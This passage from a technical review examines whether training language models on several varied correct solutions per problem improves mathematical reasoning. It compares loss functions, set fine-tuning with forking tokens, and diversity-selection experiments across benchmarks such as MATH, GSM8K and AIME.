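This second advantage is mostly a matter of quantity. At least 65% of the attempts gave wrong answers, so the 9B model's 30 attempts per problem yielded at most about 10.5 correct solutions. The paper reports 11 unique ones, so nearly every correct solution must have counted as unique, which suggests a criterion close to exact text matching. The advantage might be much smaller if solutions were compared by equation list or approach.

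The smaller model's solutions also contained more faulty reasoning. In a manual check of 50 solutions per model, its false positive rate was 7% higher than the larger model's on MATH and 2% higher on GSM8K. Samples of 50 are too small to establish such small differences, but a similar trend appeared when Gemini 1.5 Pro graded 500 solutions.

Bansal and colleagues then trained three student models on each dataset. The gains below are relative, so a 6% gain would raise a student's accuracy from 30% to 31.8%.

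| Student | Gain on MATH from using the 9B model's solutions (low budget, high budget) | Gain on GSM8K (low budget, high budget) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.0%, 5.8% | 4.2%, 1.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | 3.8%, 2.0% | 1.5%, none |
| Gemma2-27B | 5.8%, 4.3% | 1.2%, 1.5% |

The gains are small but consistent. The last row is surprising because the 27B model learned more from a weaker model's solutions than from its own. The students trained on the 9B model's solutions showed no more faulty reasoning than the others, according to Gemini's grading. The results were less consistent on programming tasks.

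The benefit came from making more attempts. When each teacher had only one attempt per problem, the 9B model's solutions produced worse students than the 27B model's. Bansal and colleagues also compared three versions of the 9B model's data for MATH: one attempt per problem, 30 attempts with only one correct solution kept, and 30 attempts with every correct solution kept. All three student models did best with the last version and worst with the first. The second version did better than the first because it included solutions to more problems.

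The gap between the last two bears more directly on the question of variety. Bansal and colleagues describe training for a fixed number of steps on each dataset. If they did so here, the students given one solution per problem were trained on each solution about eleven times as often as the other students were. In that case, the comparison is between repeating a solution and replacing the repeats with differently worded solutions, although keeping every correct solution also gives easy problems more weight.

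Mixing the teachers helped less than Yuan and colleagues' results might suggest. At the high budget, Bansal and colleagues split the compute evenly between 5 attempts by the 27B model and 15 by the 9B model. Two of the three students did worse with the mixture, and the third did slightly better. Some of the benefit of pooling may therefore come from the larger sampling budgets that usually accompany it.

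The sizes of Google's Gemini 1.5 models are not public, so Bansal and colleagues matched prices instead. Pro's output cost 35 times as much as Flash's, so they compared one attempt by Pro with 35 by Flash. Training on Flash's solutions gave the three students relative gains of 31.6%, 14.4% and 10.9% over training on Pro's. Five attempts by Flash, at about a seventh of the price of Pro's one, still gave gains of 19.1%, 9.8% and 5.7%. Much of the improvement must come from solving more problems, since Pro's single attempt succeeded on 61.1% of them, compared with 69% for five attempts by Flash and 81% for 35.

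The 9B model had an advantage only when solutions could be checked against known answers. Without those answers, students trained on the 27B model's solutions did slightly better, whether Bansal and colleagues kept every solution or had a language model filter out the bad ones. Flash kept its advantage over Pro, but without any filtering, two of the three students did better with 5 solutions per problem than with 35, probably because the larger set contained more wrong answers.

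## How the training loss treats several correct solutions

Once a developer has chosen the solutions, their effect on the student depends on the training loss, which is the quantity that fine-tuning reduces. In ordinary SFT, the loss is the mean negative log-likelihood of the N problem-solution pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights θ writes solution y to problem x. It is the product of the probabilities of the solution's tokens, so its logarithm is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

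### Copies change the target

Suppose a training set has eight copies of solution A to a problem and two copies of solution B. Let q(y) be each solution's share of the data and p(y) its probability under the model. The mean loss on this problem splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y) = -\sum_y q(y)\log q(y) + \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The first part is the entropy of the data, which doesn't depend on the model. The second is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model writes A 80% of the time and B 20%. That minimum is 0.50 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If deduplication leaves one copy of each solution, the best fit becomes 50% each, with a loss of 0.69 nats.

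| Model's probabilities for A and B | Loss on eight copies of A and two of B | Loss on one copy of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.93 | 2.31 |

Deduplication therefore raises B's share of the problem's weight from 20% to 50% and reduces the problem's total weight in the loss.

Single-attempt accuracy can stay the same despite this change. Suppose the student carries these shares over to new problems, half of which it can solve only by A's method and half only by B's. Its pass@1 is 0.5 with either set of shares, but with five attempts it solves 84% of the problems if the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and 97% if they are equal. Yuan and colleagues compared deduplicated and undeduplicated data mainly on one greedy attempt per question, which would not show such a difference.

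Real models also fall short of the best fit. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, confirmed across several model families that SFT narrows the range of a model's outputs. They think this happens because the model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgets some of what it learned in pretraining. They tested losses that reduce these effects, including focal loss, which multiplies each token's loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. Tokens that the model predicts confidently then count for less.

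Suppose A and B differ at a single token, and the data has the same 80/20 split. With γ = 2, focal loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of about 0.63 and B about 0.37. Another loss, GEM, has the same effect as applying the ordinary loss to a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, so the model's own probabilities end up flatter than the data. With its sharpening parameter at 0.5, the best fit is 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B. Both losses shift probability towards the rarer solution, as deduplication does, but the developer doesn't have to decide which solutions are duplicates. Klypa and Cherednichenko combined the two into a loss called TOFU, and report that it increased variety while keeping quality high.

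### Adding probabilities before taking the logarithm

A different approach is to add up the probabilities of all the known correct solutions, B, and then take the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{marginal}} = -\log \sum_{y \in B} p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is the marginal-likelihood loss. If B contained every correct solution, the sum would be the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the logarithm of that chance as a training objective, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the chance itself.

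The gradient shows how the loss divides its weight between solutions. Write S for the sum. The derivative of log S is the derivative of S divided by S, and the derivative of each p is p times the derivative of log p, so

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{marginal}} = -\sum_{y \in B} \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{S}\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Each correct solution's weight is its share of the probability that the model already gives to correct solutions. If the model gives the only two correct solutions, A and B, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The ordinary loss on one copy of each would weight them equally.

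These weights can widen the gap between the solutions. Suppose again that A and B differ at one token and the model chooses the token by comparing scores. A training step changes each correct option's score in proportion to its weight minus its current probability. Under the ordinary loss with equal weights, A's score rises by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 units and B's by 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so B catches up. Under the marginal-likelihood loss, A's score rises by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and B's by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so A pulls further ahead. The marginal-likelihood loss reaches zero once the two probabilities add up to 1, even if the model always writes A and never B.

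The ordinary loss on eight copies of A and two of B would produce the same step, because the shares in the data match the relative probabilities the model currently gives A and B. This happens more generally when a model trains on its own correct samples without deduplication. *RL2ML* (2026) states the underlying result that the average gradient over successful samples estimates the gradient of the logarithm of the success rate. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the samples then stay fixed, so the target remains 80/20, whereas the weights in the marginal-likelihood loss change with the model.

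Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, identified this feedback as a problem when training a model to turn instructions into programs. They knew only the correct result of each instruction, and an average of at least 1,600 programs per example produced it, nearly all of them by misreading the instruction. If a wrong program is 100 times as probable as the right one, it gets about 99% of the weight. They proposed spreading the weight more evenly by using

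$$\frac{p(y)^\beta}{\sum_{y' \in B} p(y')^\beta}$$

with β between 0 and 1. At β = 1 these are the marginal-likelihood weights, and as β approaches 0 they become equal. With β = 0.25, a hundredfold difference in probability gives weights of 76% and 24%. More even weights help a sound but rare solution, but they also help a rare solution that reached the right answer by luck.

### A comparison of the losses

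Ni, Inala and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Math Reasoning from Self-Sampled Correct and Partially-Correct Solutions*, compared these losses on GSM8K problems with solutions written as short Python programs. They trained the 125-million and 2.7-billion-parameter versions of GPT-Neo, an open language model. At each training step, the model wrote one solution to every problem in the batch. They stored the solution if its answer was right, its syntax tree was new for that problem, and it was within a line limit. In preliminary tests, storing trivial variants made the results much worse.

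They also tried storing partially correct solutions. If an attempt failed, they kept it up to the last step at which its variables had the same values as at some point in a stored solution. The model could train on this fragment and later try to complete it. The table gives results for the smaller model on held-out problems.

| Loss | Fragments stored | Correct solutions per problem | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
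|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, reference solution only | No | 1 | 7.4% | 12.7% | 22.7% |
| Marginal likelihood | No | 1.48 | 6.9% | 13.3% | 23.7% |
| Intermediate, β = 0.25 | No | 1.57 | 7.5% | 14.5% | 27.3% |
| Ordinary, all stored solutions | No | 1.76 | 7.6% | 16.5% | 32.3% |
| Marginal likelihood | Yes | 1.40 | 5.5% | 11.0% | 18.7% |
| Intermediate, β = 0.25 | Yes | 1.62 | 7.2% | 14.9% | 27.9% |
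| Ordinary, all stored solutions | Yes | 2.00 | 7.5% | 17.5% | 35.0% |

The ordinary loss on all stored solutions did best. Pass@1 hardly changed, but the advantage grew with the number of attempts. Marginal likelihood added almost nothing to training on the reference solution, presumably because the model already gave that solution a higher probability and kept giving it most of the weight. Marginal likelihood did even worse with fragments, and Ni and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes put all its weight on an unfinished solution.

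The loss functions also affected the results in other ways. The model generated its own training data, so a loss that encouraged variety led to more stored solutions, which encouraged more variety. Ni and colleagues summed the ordinary loss over each problem's solutions, which gave more weight to problems with more solutions, whereas marginal likelihood gives every problem a total weight of one. The comparison therefore supports equal weighting but doesn't isolate its effect.

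Training on stored solutions and fragments raised the larger model's pass@100 from 35.5% to 44.5%, again without a gain in pass@1. But Ni and colleagues evaluated each model at the checkpoint with its highest pass@1. With only the reference solution, pass@100 peaked early in training and then fell. Adding sampled solutions slowed the fall but did not raise the peak. The extra solutions seem mainly to have preserved variety the model already had, and stopping training early would have preserved much of it too.

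### Giving each solution its own token

Even when all solutions to a problem have equal weight, ordinary SFT fits them with one probability distribution. In *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens*, Jia, Wang and Kasiviswanathan (2025) instead put one of several special tokens before each solution. Their method, set supervised fine-tuning (SSFT), trains the model to start a different kind of reasoning after each token. A user can then get varied attempts by changing the token rather than raising the temperature.

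Nobody decides in advance which token goes with which kind of solution. For each problem, the training program calculates the current loss of every solution after every token, averaged over the solution's first 1,000 or so tokens. It then finds the pairing with the lowest total loss, using each token at most once. For example, suppose two tokens and two solutions have these losses:

| | Solution A | Solution B |
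|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Token 2 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Pairing token 1 with A and token 2 with B costs 2.4, while the opposite pairing costs 2.1. The program chooses the second, even though A has a lower loss than B after either token. With M solutions $r^{(j)}$ and special tokens $g^{(i)}$, the best pairing is

$$\hat\sigma = \arg\min_\sigma \sum_{j=1}^{M} c\left(g^{(\sigma(j))}, r^{(j)}\right)$$

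where c is the average loss and σ assigns a different token to each solution. The program then updates the model on the ordinary loss of each solution after its assigned token:

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log p_\theta\left(r^{(j)} \mid x, g^{(\hat\sigma(j))}\right)$$

A token that predicts one kind of solution slightly better tends to get more solutions of that kind, so small differences between the tokens grow during training. Marginal likelihood has similar feedback, but here every solution still gets a token and contributes to the loss.

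Jia and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with four solutions each, using six special tokens. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini, Claude and gpt-oss-120b. The table shows percentage scores on the AIME competition.

| Training | 2024, pass@1 | 2025, pass@1 | 2025, majority vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution per question, from gpt-oss-120b | 57.8 | 48.8 | 73.3 |
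| Four solutions, ordinary SFT | 58.2 | 52.0 | 76.7 |
| Four solutions, random pairing | 61.8 | 55.1 | 80.0 |
| Four solutions, best pairing (SSFT) | 64.1 | 58.1 | 86.7 |

Trained on the same four solutions per question, SSFT scored about six points higher than ordinary SFT on single attempts. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gap in majority voting equals three problems.

More than half of the single-attempt gain also appeared with random pairing, where the program drew a new pairing at each step. For single attempts, however, Jia and colleagues chose each of these two models' token by how widely training had matched it. They also compared the models after a short round of reinforcement learning that taught them only which token to use, and this comparison is better evidence that the pairing itself matters. Random pairing did no better than ordinary SFT, with both at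 about 60% on the 2024 problems and 54% on the 2025 ones, while SSFT reached 64.2% and 58.8%.

With SSFT, the tokens learned to produce solutions of consistently different typical lengths, and two of the six produced shorter and less accurate reasoning. With random pairing, the choice of token made no clear difference. It is less certain that the tokens stand for different mathematical approaches, and they may partly reflect the teachers' styles. When Jia and colleagues used the same four sources for every question, one token became tied to R1's solutions and another to Gemini's. They presented the method at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Their summary, *Diverse reasoning traces teach LLMs to make better decisions*, describes a problem on which different tokens led to algebra, geometry and a division into cases.

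The gains were smaller on smaller models. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 2.0 and 1.2 points higher on the two AIME sets with SSFT than with ordinary SFT. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a larger public dataset of 93,000 questions, with two to four solutions each, gained 5.1 and 1.4 points.

### Theory for many correct answers

SFT trains a model to match the distribution of solutions in the data, but a user usually needs only one correct solution. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what a learner can achieve if it aims only for correctness. The learner sees questions drawn at random, each with one answer from a demonstrator. A hidden rule determines which answers to a question are correct, and there may be very many. They assume that this rule belongs to a known, finite set of candidate rules R, but the demonstrator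 may choose among the correct answers in any way and may sometimes be wrong. Their main result is that, with enough examples, a learner can come as close as desired to the demonstrator's accuracy. Halving the remaining gap in accuracy takes about four times as many examples in the worst case, but only about twice as many if every demonstration is correct.

The usual assumption is that the demonstrator's way of choosing answers belongs to a small known class. Under that assumption, maximum likelihood, the principle behind the ordinary SFT loss, learns efficiently. It can fail if only the rule that determines which answers are correct belongs to a small class. Suppose the true rule accepts 11 answers to a question, a false rule accepts 10, and the only answer they share is the one the demonstrator always gives. A learner chooses between two models, each of which spreads its probability evenly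 over one rule's answers. Maximum likelihood selects the false rule's model because it gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 1/10 instead of 1/11. The learner is then right one time in ten, however many demonstrations it sees.

The learner that Joshi and colleagues propose keeps a weight for every candidate rule, starting at 1, and gives the answer with the most total weight behind it. In the simplest case, where every demonstration is correct, it then removes every rule that rejects the demonstrated answer. It doubles the weight of each rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own answer. The total weight never rises above its starting value, |R|, while the true rule's weight doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes we therefore have $2^M \le |R|$, so 1,024 candidate rules allow at most ten mistakes. For m randomly drawn questions with correct demonstrations,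 a version of this learner falls short of perfect accuracy by at most

$$\frac{16\log|R| + 12\log(2/\delta)}{m}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of correct answers per question does not appear in the bound. If the learner may give k answers and needs only one to be right, the mistake limit falls to $\log_{k+1}|R|$, or five mistakes for 1,024 rules and k = 3. When demonstrations may be wrong, the learner lowers the weight of a rule that rejects one instead of removing the rule.

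These results don't show that ordinary SFT fails in practice, because a pretrained language model generalises in ways that the counterexamples exclude. The bound is also far too loose to predict anything about real models. If the candidate rules were all the settings of a model with 7 billion 32-bit parameters, the bound would require trillions of demonstrations.

In the theory, once the learner has seen a correct answer to a question, an exact copy removes no further rules, but a different correct answer can remove rules that wrongly reject it. Joshi and colleagues don't compare a second answer with a new question, which could remove more rules.

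Two later papers consider learners with more information. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) derives limits on a learner's mistakes under three kinds of feedback, including one that reveals every correct answer. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) finds that if no question has more than ℓ correct answers, what a learner can learn from demonstrations depends on the overlaps between up to ℓ + 1 candidate rules. Solutions to real mathematics problems can be worded in so many acceptable ways that ℓ would be enormous unless it counted approaches instead of texts.

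### Why variety might help

Three explanations for the benefits of varied solutions recur in this literature. Ni and colleagues argue that a model trained repeatedly on one solution becomes overconfident in it. If so, extra solutions should slow the loss of variety during training, which their results confirm. This explanation also suggests that rewording alone should help. Yuan and colleagues saw no such benefit from skipping deduplication, but their deduplicated data already had several wordings for most problems, so the first few rewordings could still matter.

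Yuan and colleagues' own explanation is that a model learns which steps are interchangeable. If so, training on solutions that differ only in the order of their steps should improve accuracy, especially for weak models. Yuan and colleagues found larger gains in weaker models, but other explanations predict that too. In Ni and colleagues' data, small changes such as swapping the two sides of an addition were more common than new methods, and training on these solutions raised pass@100 but not pass@1. If the model had learned to understand arithmetic better, pass@1 should have risen too. This result is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the stored solutions also included some new methods.

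Varied solutions may also spread a model's probability over more methods, so that its attempts are less likely to fail together. The gain should then be small for one attempt and grow with the number of attempts. Ni and colleagues' smaller model fits this pattern closely, since with complete stored solutions and the ordinary loss it gained 0.2 points on pass@1, 3.8 on pass@10 and 9.6 on pass@100. But a model that only avoided memorising one text would show a similar pattern. Spreading probability also doesn't explain why Yuan and colleagues' models improved by about five points on a single greedy attempt. Those models must have learned something else from the extra solutions, such as new calculations or, as some researchers propose for long solutions, general habits of reasoning.

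To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to vary methods, wording and the order of steps one at a time.

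## Varying diversity while the number of solutions stays fixed

The most direct way to test whether variety helps is to train copies of a model on the same problems, with the same number of correct solutions to each, and change only how much those solutions differ. Suppose there are 1,000 problems with ten correct solutions each. One training set could contain the four most similar solutions to each problem, another the four most different, and a third four chosen at random. Each set has 4,000 problem-solution pairs and gives every problem the same weight. If the most varied set produces the best model, neither the number of solutions nor the number of problems can explain the improvement.

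The random set matters because it is roughly what a developer gets without selecting for variety. If training on it works as well as training on the most varied set, and both work better than training on the set of most similar solutions, then near-copies are wasteful but selecting for variety is not worth the effort.

The most varied solutions to a problem may also be longer, come from more teachers or contain more mistakes. A careful experimenter would check for these differences and train several models on each set. Yuan and colleagues' data allowed only a rough version of this test, because their sets of similar size probably differed in how well they covered hard problems. Zhang and colleagues compared sets of equal size, but evaluated the trained models mainly after reinforcement learning, which can change the result.

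Comparing training sets of equal size does not isolate the effect of diversity if their questions differ. In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on sets of 10,000 questions with one DeepSeek-R1 solution each. They chose one set at random and another to favour solutions that used five to eight reasoning strategies, such as backtracking or checking a result. Accuracy on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH test problems, was 61.3% with the random set and 63.5% with the other. They concluded that varied reasoning matters more than varied questions. But harder questions probably require more strategies, so the second set may have been more effective because its questions were harder. The experiment also tested variety within a solution rather than across several solutions to the same problem.

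### The most and least similar solutions to the same questions

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closest to the ideal design in *Exploring Solution Divergence and Its Effect on Large Language Model Problem Solving*. They first compared 17 language models and found that those with more varied solutions to one group of problems generally solved more of a second group. Greater ability might itself make a model's solutions more varied, so this correlation can't show that variety helps. They therefore also ran a training experiment.

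They measure the distance $\delta_{ij}$ between two solutions by edit distance or by the cosine distance between sentence embeddings. To score a whole set, they treat the solutions as points in a network with stronger links between similar ones, and use the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the network. For the version they use to select training data, they show that this reduces to

$$\zeta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\delta_{ij}$$

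where M is the number of solutions. With four solutions, the score is three times the average distance between pairs. It therefore has the same weakness as the distances it uses, which often can't tell a new approach from new wording.

The experiment covered three tasks. The first two were mathematics, tested on MATH-500, and writing short Python functions, tested on 100 problems from the MBPP+ benchmark. For both, Li and colleagues had models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write at least ten correct solutions to each training question, with a prompt that asked for a different method each time. They created the third task, Maze, in which the model must get from one corner of a grid to a target by moving right or up, without touching blocked points. A program listed the valid paths through each maze and picked ten at random.

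For each question, they scored every combination of four solutions (210 combinations if the question has ten solutions). They put the highest-scoring combination in one training set and the lowest-scoring one in another. Both sets in a pair covered the same 2,000 mathematics questions, 98 programming questions or 250 mazes. The table shows how many percentage points four student models gained from training on the more varied set instead of the less varied one.

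| Task | Measure | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | pass@1 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −2.4 | +3.7 | −0.2 |
| Maze | pass@10 | +8.6 | +4.6 | +9.8 | +11.0 | +8.5 |
| Mathematics | pass@1 | +2.5 | +0.4 | +1.6 | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| Mathematics | pass@10 | +8.6 | +4.4 | +8.2 | +8.2 | +7.4 |
| Programming | pass@1 | +3.1 | +1.0 | −1.9 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
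| Programming | pass@10 | +12.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | +2.8 |

Across all twelve comparisons, the average gain was 0.65 points on pass@1 and 6.2 on pass@10. The Maze and mathematics tests have 500 questions each, so by Wang's rule of thumb a gap of at least 4.4 points is statistically significant. All eight pass@10 gains on these tests are that large. The programming test has 100 questions, so the threshold is nearly 10 points, and only one pass@10 gain reaches it. Li and colleagues attribute the weak programming results to the small training set, which the models quickly overfitted.

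They did not repeat the training runs, but for the two smallest models they sampled answers to the test questions ten times from each trained model. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 34.7% on Maze pass@10 after training on similar paths and 44.7% after training on varied ones, so chance in sampling the answers can't explain the gap. Chance variation between training runs could explain it, but is unlikely to have led to better results with the varied set for all four models on both Maze and mathematics.

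The Maze result is the best evidence in this literature that variety itself has an effect, because the task rules out most other explanations. All paths to a given target have the same length (twelve moves for a target eight steps right and four steps up), so path length can't explain the result. Differences in teacher or hidden errors can't explain it either, because a program produced all the paths and can check every step. The two training sets differ in little except how similar the four paths to each target are.

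Training on varied paths helped the models solve more mazes in ten attempts, but did not, on average, make a single attempt more likely to succeed. Qwen2.5-7B's results show how this can happen. After training on similar paths, it had a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@10 of only 36%. If every attempt at every maze had an independent 25% chance of success, its pass@10 would have been 94%, so the model must have kept repeating much the same failed path through the mazes it could not solve. Training on varied paths probably made its attempts less alike.

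The same explanation is less certain for mathematics, where the more varied solutions could also have been longer, less reliable, or from a wider mix of teachers. Li and colleagues do not compare the two sets on these points.

Raising the temperature can also make a model's attempts less alike, without new training data. Li and colleagues tried this with the two smallest models after training them on similar solutions. The table compares their pass@10 at the default temperature (0.6 or 0.7) and at 1.2 with the pass@10 of the same models trained on varied solutions.

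| Task and model | Similar solutions, default temperature | Similar solutions, temperature 1.2 | Varied solutions, default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, Llama-3.2-1B | 35.2% | 41.7% | 43.8% |
| Maze, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.0% | 42.8% | 43.6% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0% | 42.1% | 48.6% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 55.8% | 57.4% |
| Programming, Llama-3.2-1B | 39.0% | 53.0% | 51.0% |
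| Programming, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62.0% | 65.8% | 63.0% |

On Maze, the higher temperature recovered at least three quarters of the benefit of varied training data. On programming, it did better than varied data but lowered pass@1 by more than five points. Varied data kept a large advantage over the higher temperature only for the Llama model on mathematics. Much of the benefit of varied solutions therefore seems to come from making the model's output less repetitive.

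The experiment shows that training on four varied solutions is better than training on four similar ones when a model has ten attempts. It compares these two extremes without a random set, so it doesn't measure how much a developer would gain by selecting varied solutions over taking four at random.

### Problems and solutions selected by RPD

Ju and colleagues did include random sets. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 300 examples, with three long solutions for each of 100 problems, and chose both the problems and the solutions using RPD, their step-by-step measure of difference. They compared this set with several others and tested the models on AIME 2024, the hardest MATH-500 problems (Level 5) and part of OlympiadBench. The table gives the average over the three tests.

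| Training set | Problems × solutions | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 31.3% | 56.2% |
| One random solution per problem | 300 × 1 | 35.3% | 58.3% |
| Random problems and solutions | 100 × 3 | 32.8% | 59.3% |
| Selected by full-text embeddings | 100 × 3 | 34.2% | 59.3% |
| Selected by summary embeddings | 100 × 3 | 34.4% | 57.8% |
| Selected by a language model | 100 × 3 | 33.4% | 58.5% |
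| Selected by RPD | 100 × 3 | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| All solutions, unfiltered | 225 × 16 | 31.1% | 58.3% |

The paper's main result compares RPD with training on one solution per problem. RPD raised pass@16 by 2.80 points on average and by 4.99 points on AIME 2024. On pass@1, the two models tied at 14.2% on AIME, while RPD was 3.4 points higher on MATH-500 and 0.5 points lower on OlympiadBench. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 4.99-point gain amounts to about one and a half problems, averaged over four rounds of sampling. The comparison is also weak evidence about variety, because one model trained on 300 random problems and the other on 100 selected ones.

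The comparison with all 16 solutions doesn't isolate the effect of variety either. To keep the number of training updates equal, Ju and colleagues made one pass over 3,600 unfiltered examples and twelve passes over the 300 selected ones. The two training runs therefore differed in the number of problems, how often each solution was repeated and whether incomplete solutions were filtered out. Any of these differences could have produced the result from which Ju and colleagues conclude that curated variety works better than quantity.

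Only the sets with three solutions per problem come close to a fair test. RPD beat random triples by 3.4 points on pass@1 and 1.8 on pass@16. The other three selection methods did no better than random triples on pass@16. If variety of strategies is what matters, they should have scored between random triples and RPD, because all three were better than chance at finding solutions with different strategies in Ju and colleagues' own test.

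Ju and colleagues repeated the main comparison with a second student, Qwen2.5-3B. RPD again beat random triples on pass@16, by 1.5 points on average, but was 1.4 points worse on pass@1. RPD's pass@1 advantage with the first student therefore did not carry over, but its smaller pass@16 advantage appeared on all three tests for both students.

In another experiment, they replaced the model that writes RPD's summaries with a smaller one, which can change the selection, and retrained Qwen3-4B-Base. Pass@16 changed by less than one point on every test, but pass@1 on OlympiadBench dropped from 41.9% to 38.6%. A small change in the selection, or a new training run alone, can apparently move pass@1 by as much as the average gain over random triples.

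The remaining experiments compare RPD only with training on one solution per problem. RPD raised average pass@16 by 1.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and by 2.6 points for Qwen3-4B-Base with training sets enlarged to 3,000 examples. At that size, the set with one solution per problem required 3,000 different problems, but only about 1,600 had passed Ju and colleagues' quality filter. At least 1,400 must have come from outside that group, which could account for some of RPD's advantage.

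### Selecting solutions without selecting problems

The problems RPD picks may make better training data for reasons unrelated to variety. Ju and colleagues separated the choice of problems from the choice of solutions on the Level 5 problems of MATH-500. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@16.

| | Random solutions | RPD-selected solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Random problems | 49.1%, 77.2% | 50.9%, 77.4% |
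| RPD-selected problems | 49.8%, 78.4% | 52.6%, 79.3% |

Each row comes close to the direct test if Ju and colleagues used the same 100 problems for both cells. Selecting varied solutions raised pass@1 by 1.9 points on random problems and 2.8 points on selected ones, but raised pass@16 by only 0.2 and 0.9 points. The reported scores correspond to a test of 134 problems, so the standard error of each pass@16 score is about 3.5 points, and all four gains could easily be due to chance.

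The benefit is also larger on one attempt than on many, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found. If the pass@1 gains are real, solution length is one possible cause. Ju and colleagues stopped the trained models after 10,000 tokens on MATH-500 and 8,000 on OlympiadBench, but the solutions to a training problem could average up to 14,000 tokens. If RPD favoured shorter solutions, models trained on its selections would more often have finished before the cut-off. Correctness is another possible cause, because nobody checked the training answers against known ones. Ju and colleagues do not report the length or accuracy of the selected solutions.

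Ju and colleagues measured whether the students' own correct solutions became more varied. On problems that a student solved 2 to 12 times in 16 attempts, the average RPD score, multiplied by 100, was 15.8 after training on RPD triples and 15.6 after training on random ones. On problems it solved at least 13 times, the scores were 12.6 with RPD triples and 14.0 with random ones. Ju and colleagues interpret this as useful flexibility, in which the model explores on hard problems and settles on one method for easy ones. A simpler reading is that selecting varied solutions barely changed how varied the student's methods were. The wording changed more on the harder group, where a text-based diversity score was 38.2 with RPD triples and 32.5 with random ones.

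### Three approaches or three formats

Lee and colleagues tried to separate the effect of training on different methods from the effect of training on different wording. For one dataset, Qwen3-14B solved each problem by three different approaches. For the other, it wrote three solutions that used the same approach but differed in format, with one in numbered steps, one mostly in equations and one with long explanations. The researchers kept a problem only if all six solutions were correct. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B on each dataset, so the two copies had the same problems, teacher and number of solutions.

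Each training example was a single response containing all three solutions, so training raised

$$p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\; p(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

Training on three separate examples would instead raise $p(y_1 \mid x)$, $p(y_2 \mid x)$ and $p(y_3 \mid x)$. Only this teaches a model to begin with any of the three approaches, since the first kind of training teaches it to follow one approach with another. The results therefore may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning on several solutions.

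Lee and colleagues tested both models with a prompt for a single solution and with responses that contain three solutions. The single-solution scores apparently also come from OlympiadBench, since each score corresponds to a whole number of its problems.

| Test | Trained on formats | Trained on approaches |
|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench, single solution | 68.3% | 69.0% |
| OlympiadBench, average of three solutions | 55.5% | 67.6% |
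| OlympiadBench, at least one of three correct | 65.8% | 69.8% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025, average of three solutions | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025, at least one of three correct | 58.3% | 56.7% |

The two models had practically equal pass@1, so training on three approaches instead of three formats had no clear effect on that measure. Lee and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the models have the same basic ability. The model trained on approaches did use phrases such as "another method" about 40% more often.

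Most of the 12-point gap on OlympiadBench comes from the model trained on formats doing worse when it wrote three solutions, so the gap is weaker evidence for varied approaches than it looks. That model scored 68.3% when it wrote one solution and averaged only 55.5% when it wrote three. Its score with three was lower even when a problem counted as solved if any of the three solutions was correct. One possible reason is that the equation-only format leaves little room for reasoning. The model trained on approaches lost much less accuracy on average, but counting a problem as solved if any of its three solutions was correct raised its score only 0.7 points above its score with one.

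On AIME, the model trained on formats scored 1.6 points higher when a problem counted as solved if any of three attempts was correct. The two years of AIME exams have 60 problems in total, so this lead is a single problem. Lee and colleagues report one training run for each dataset.

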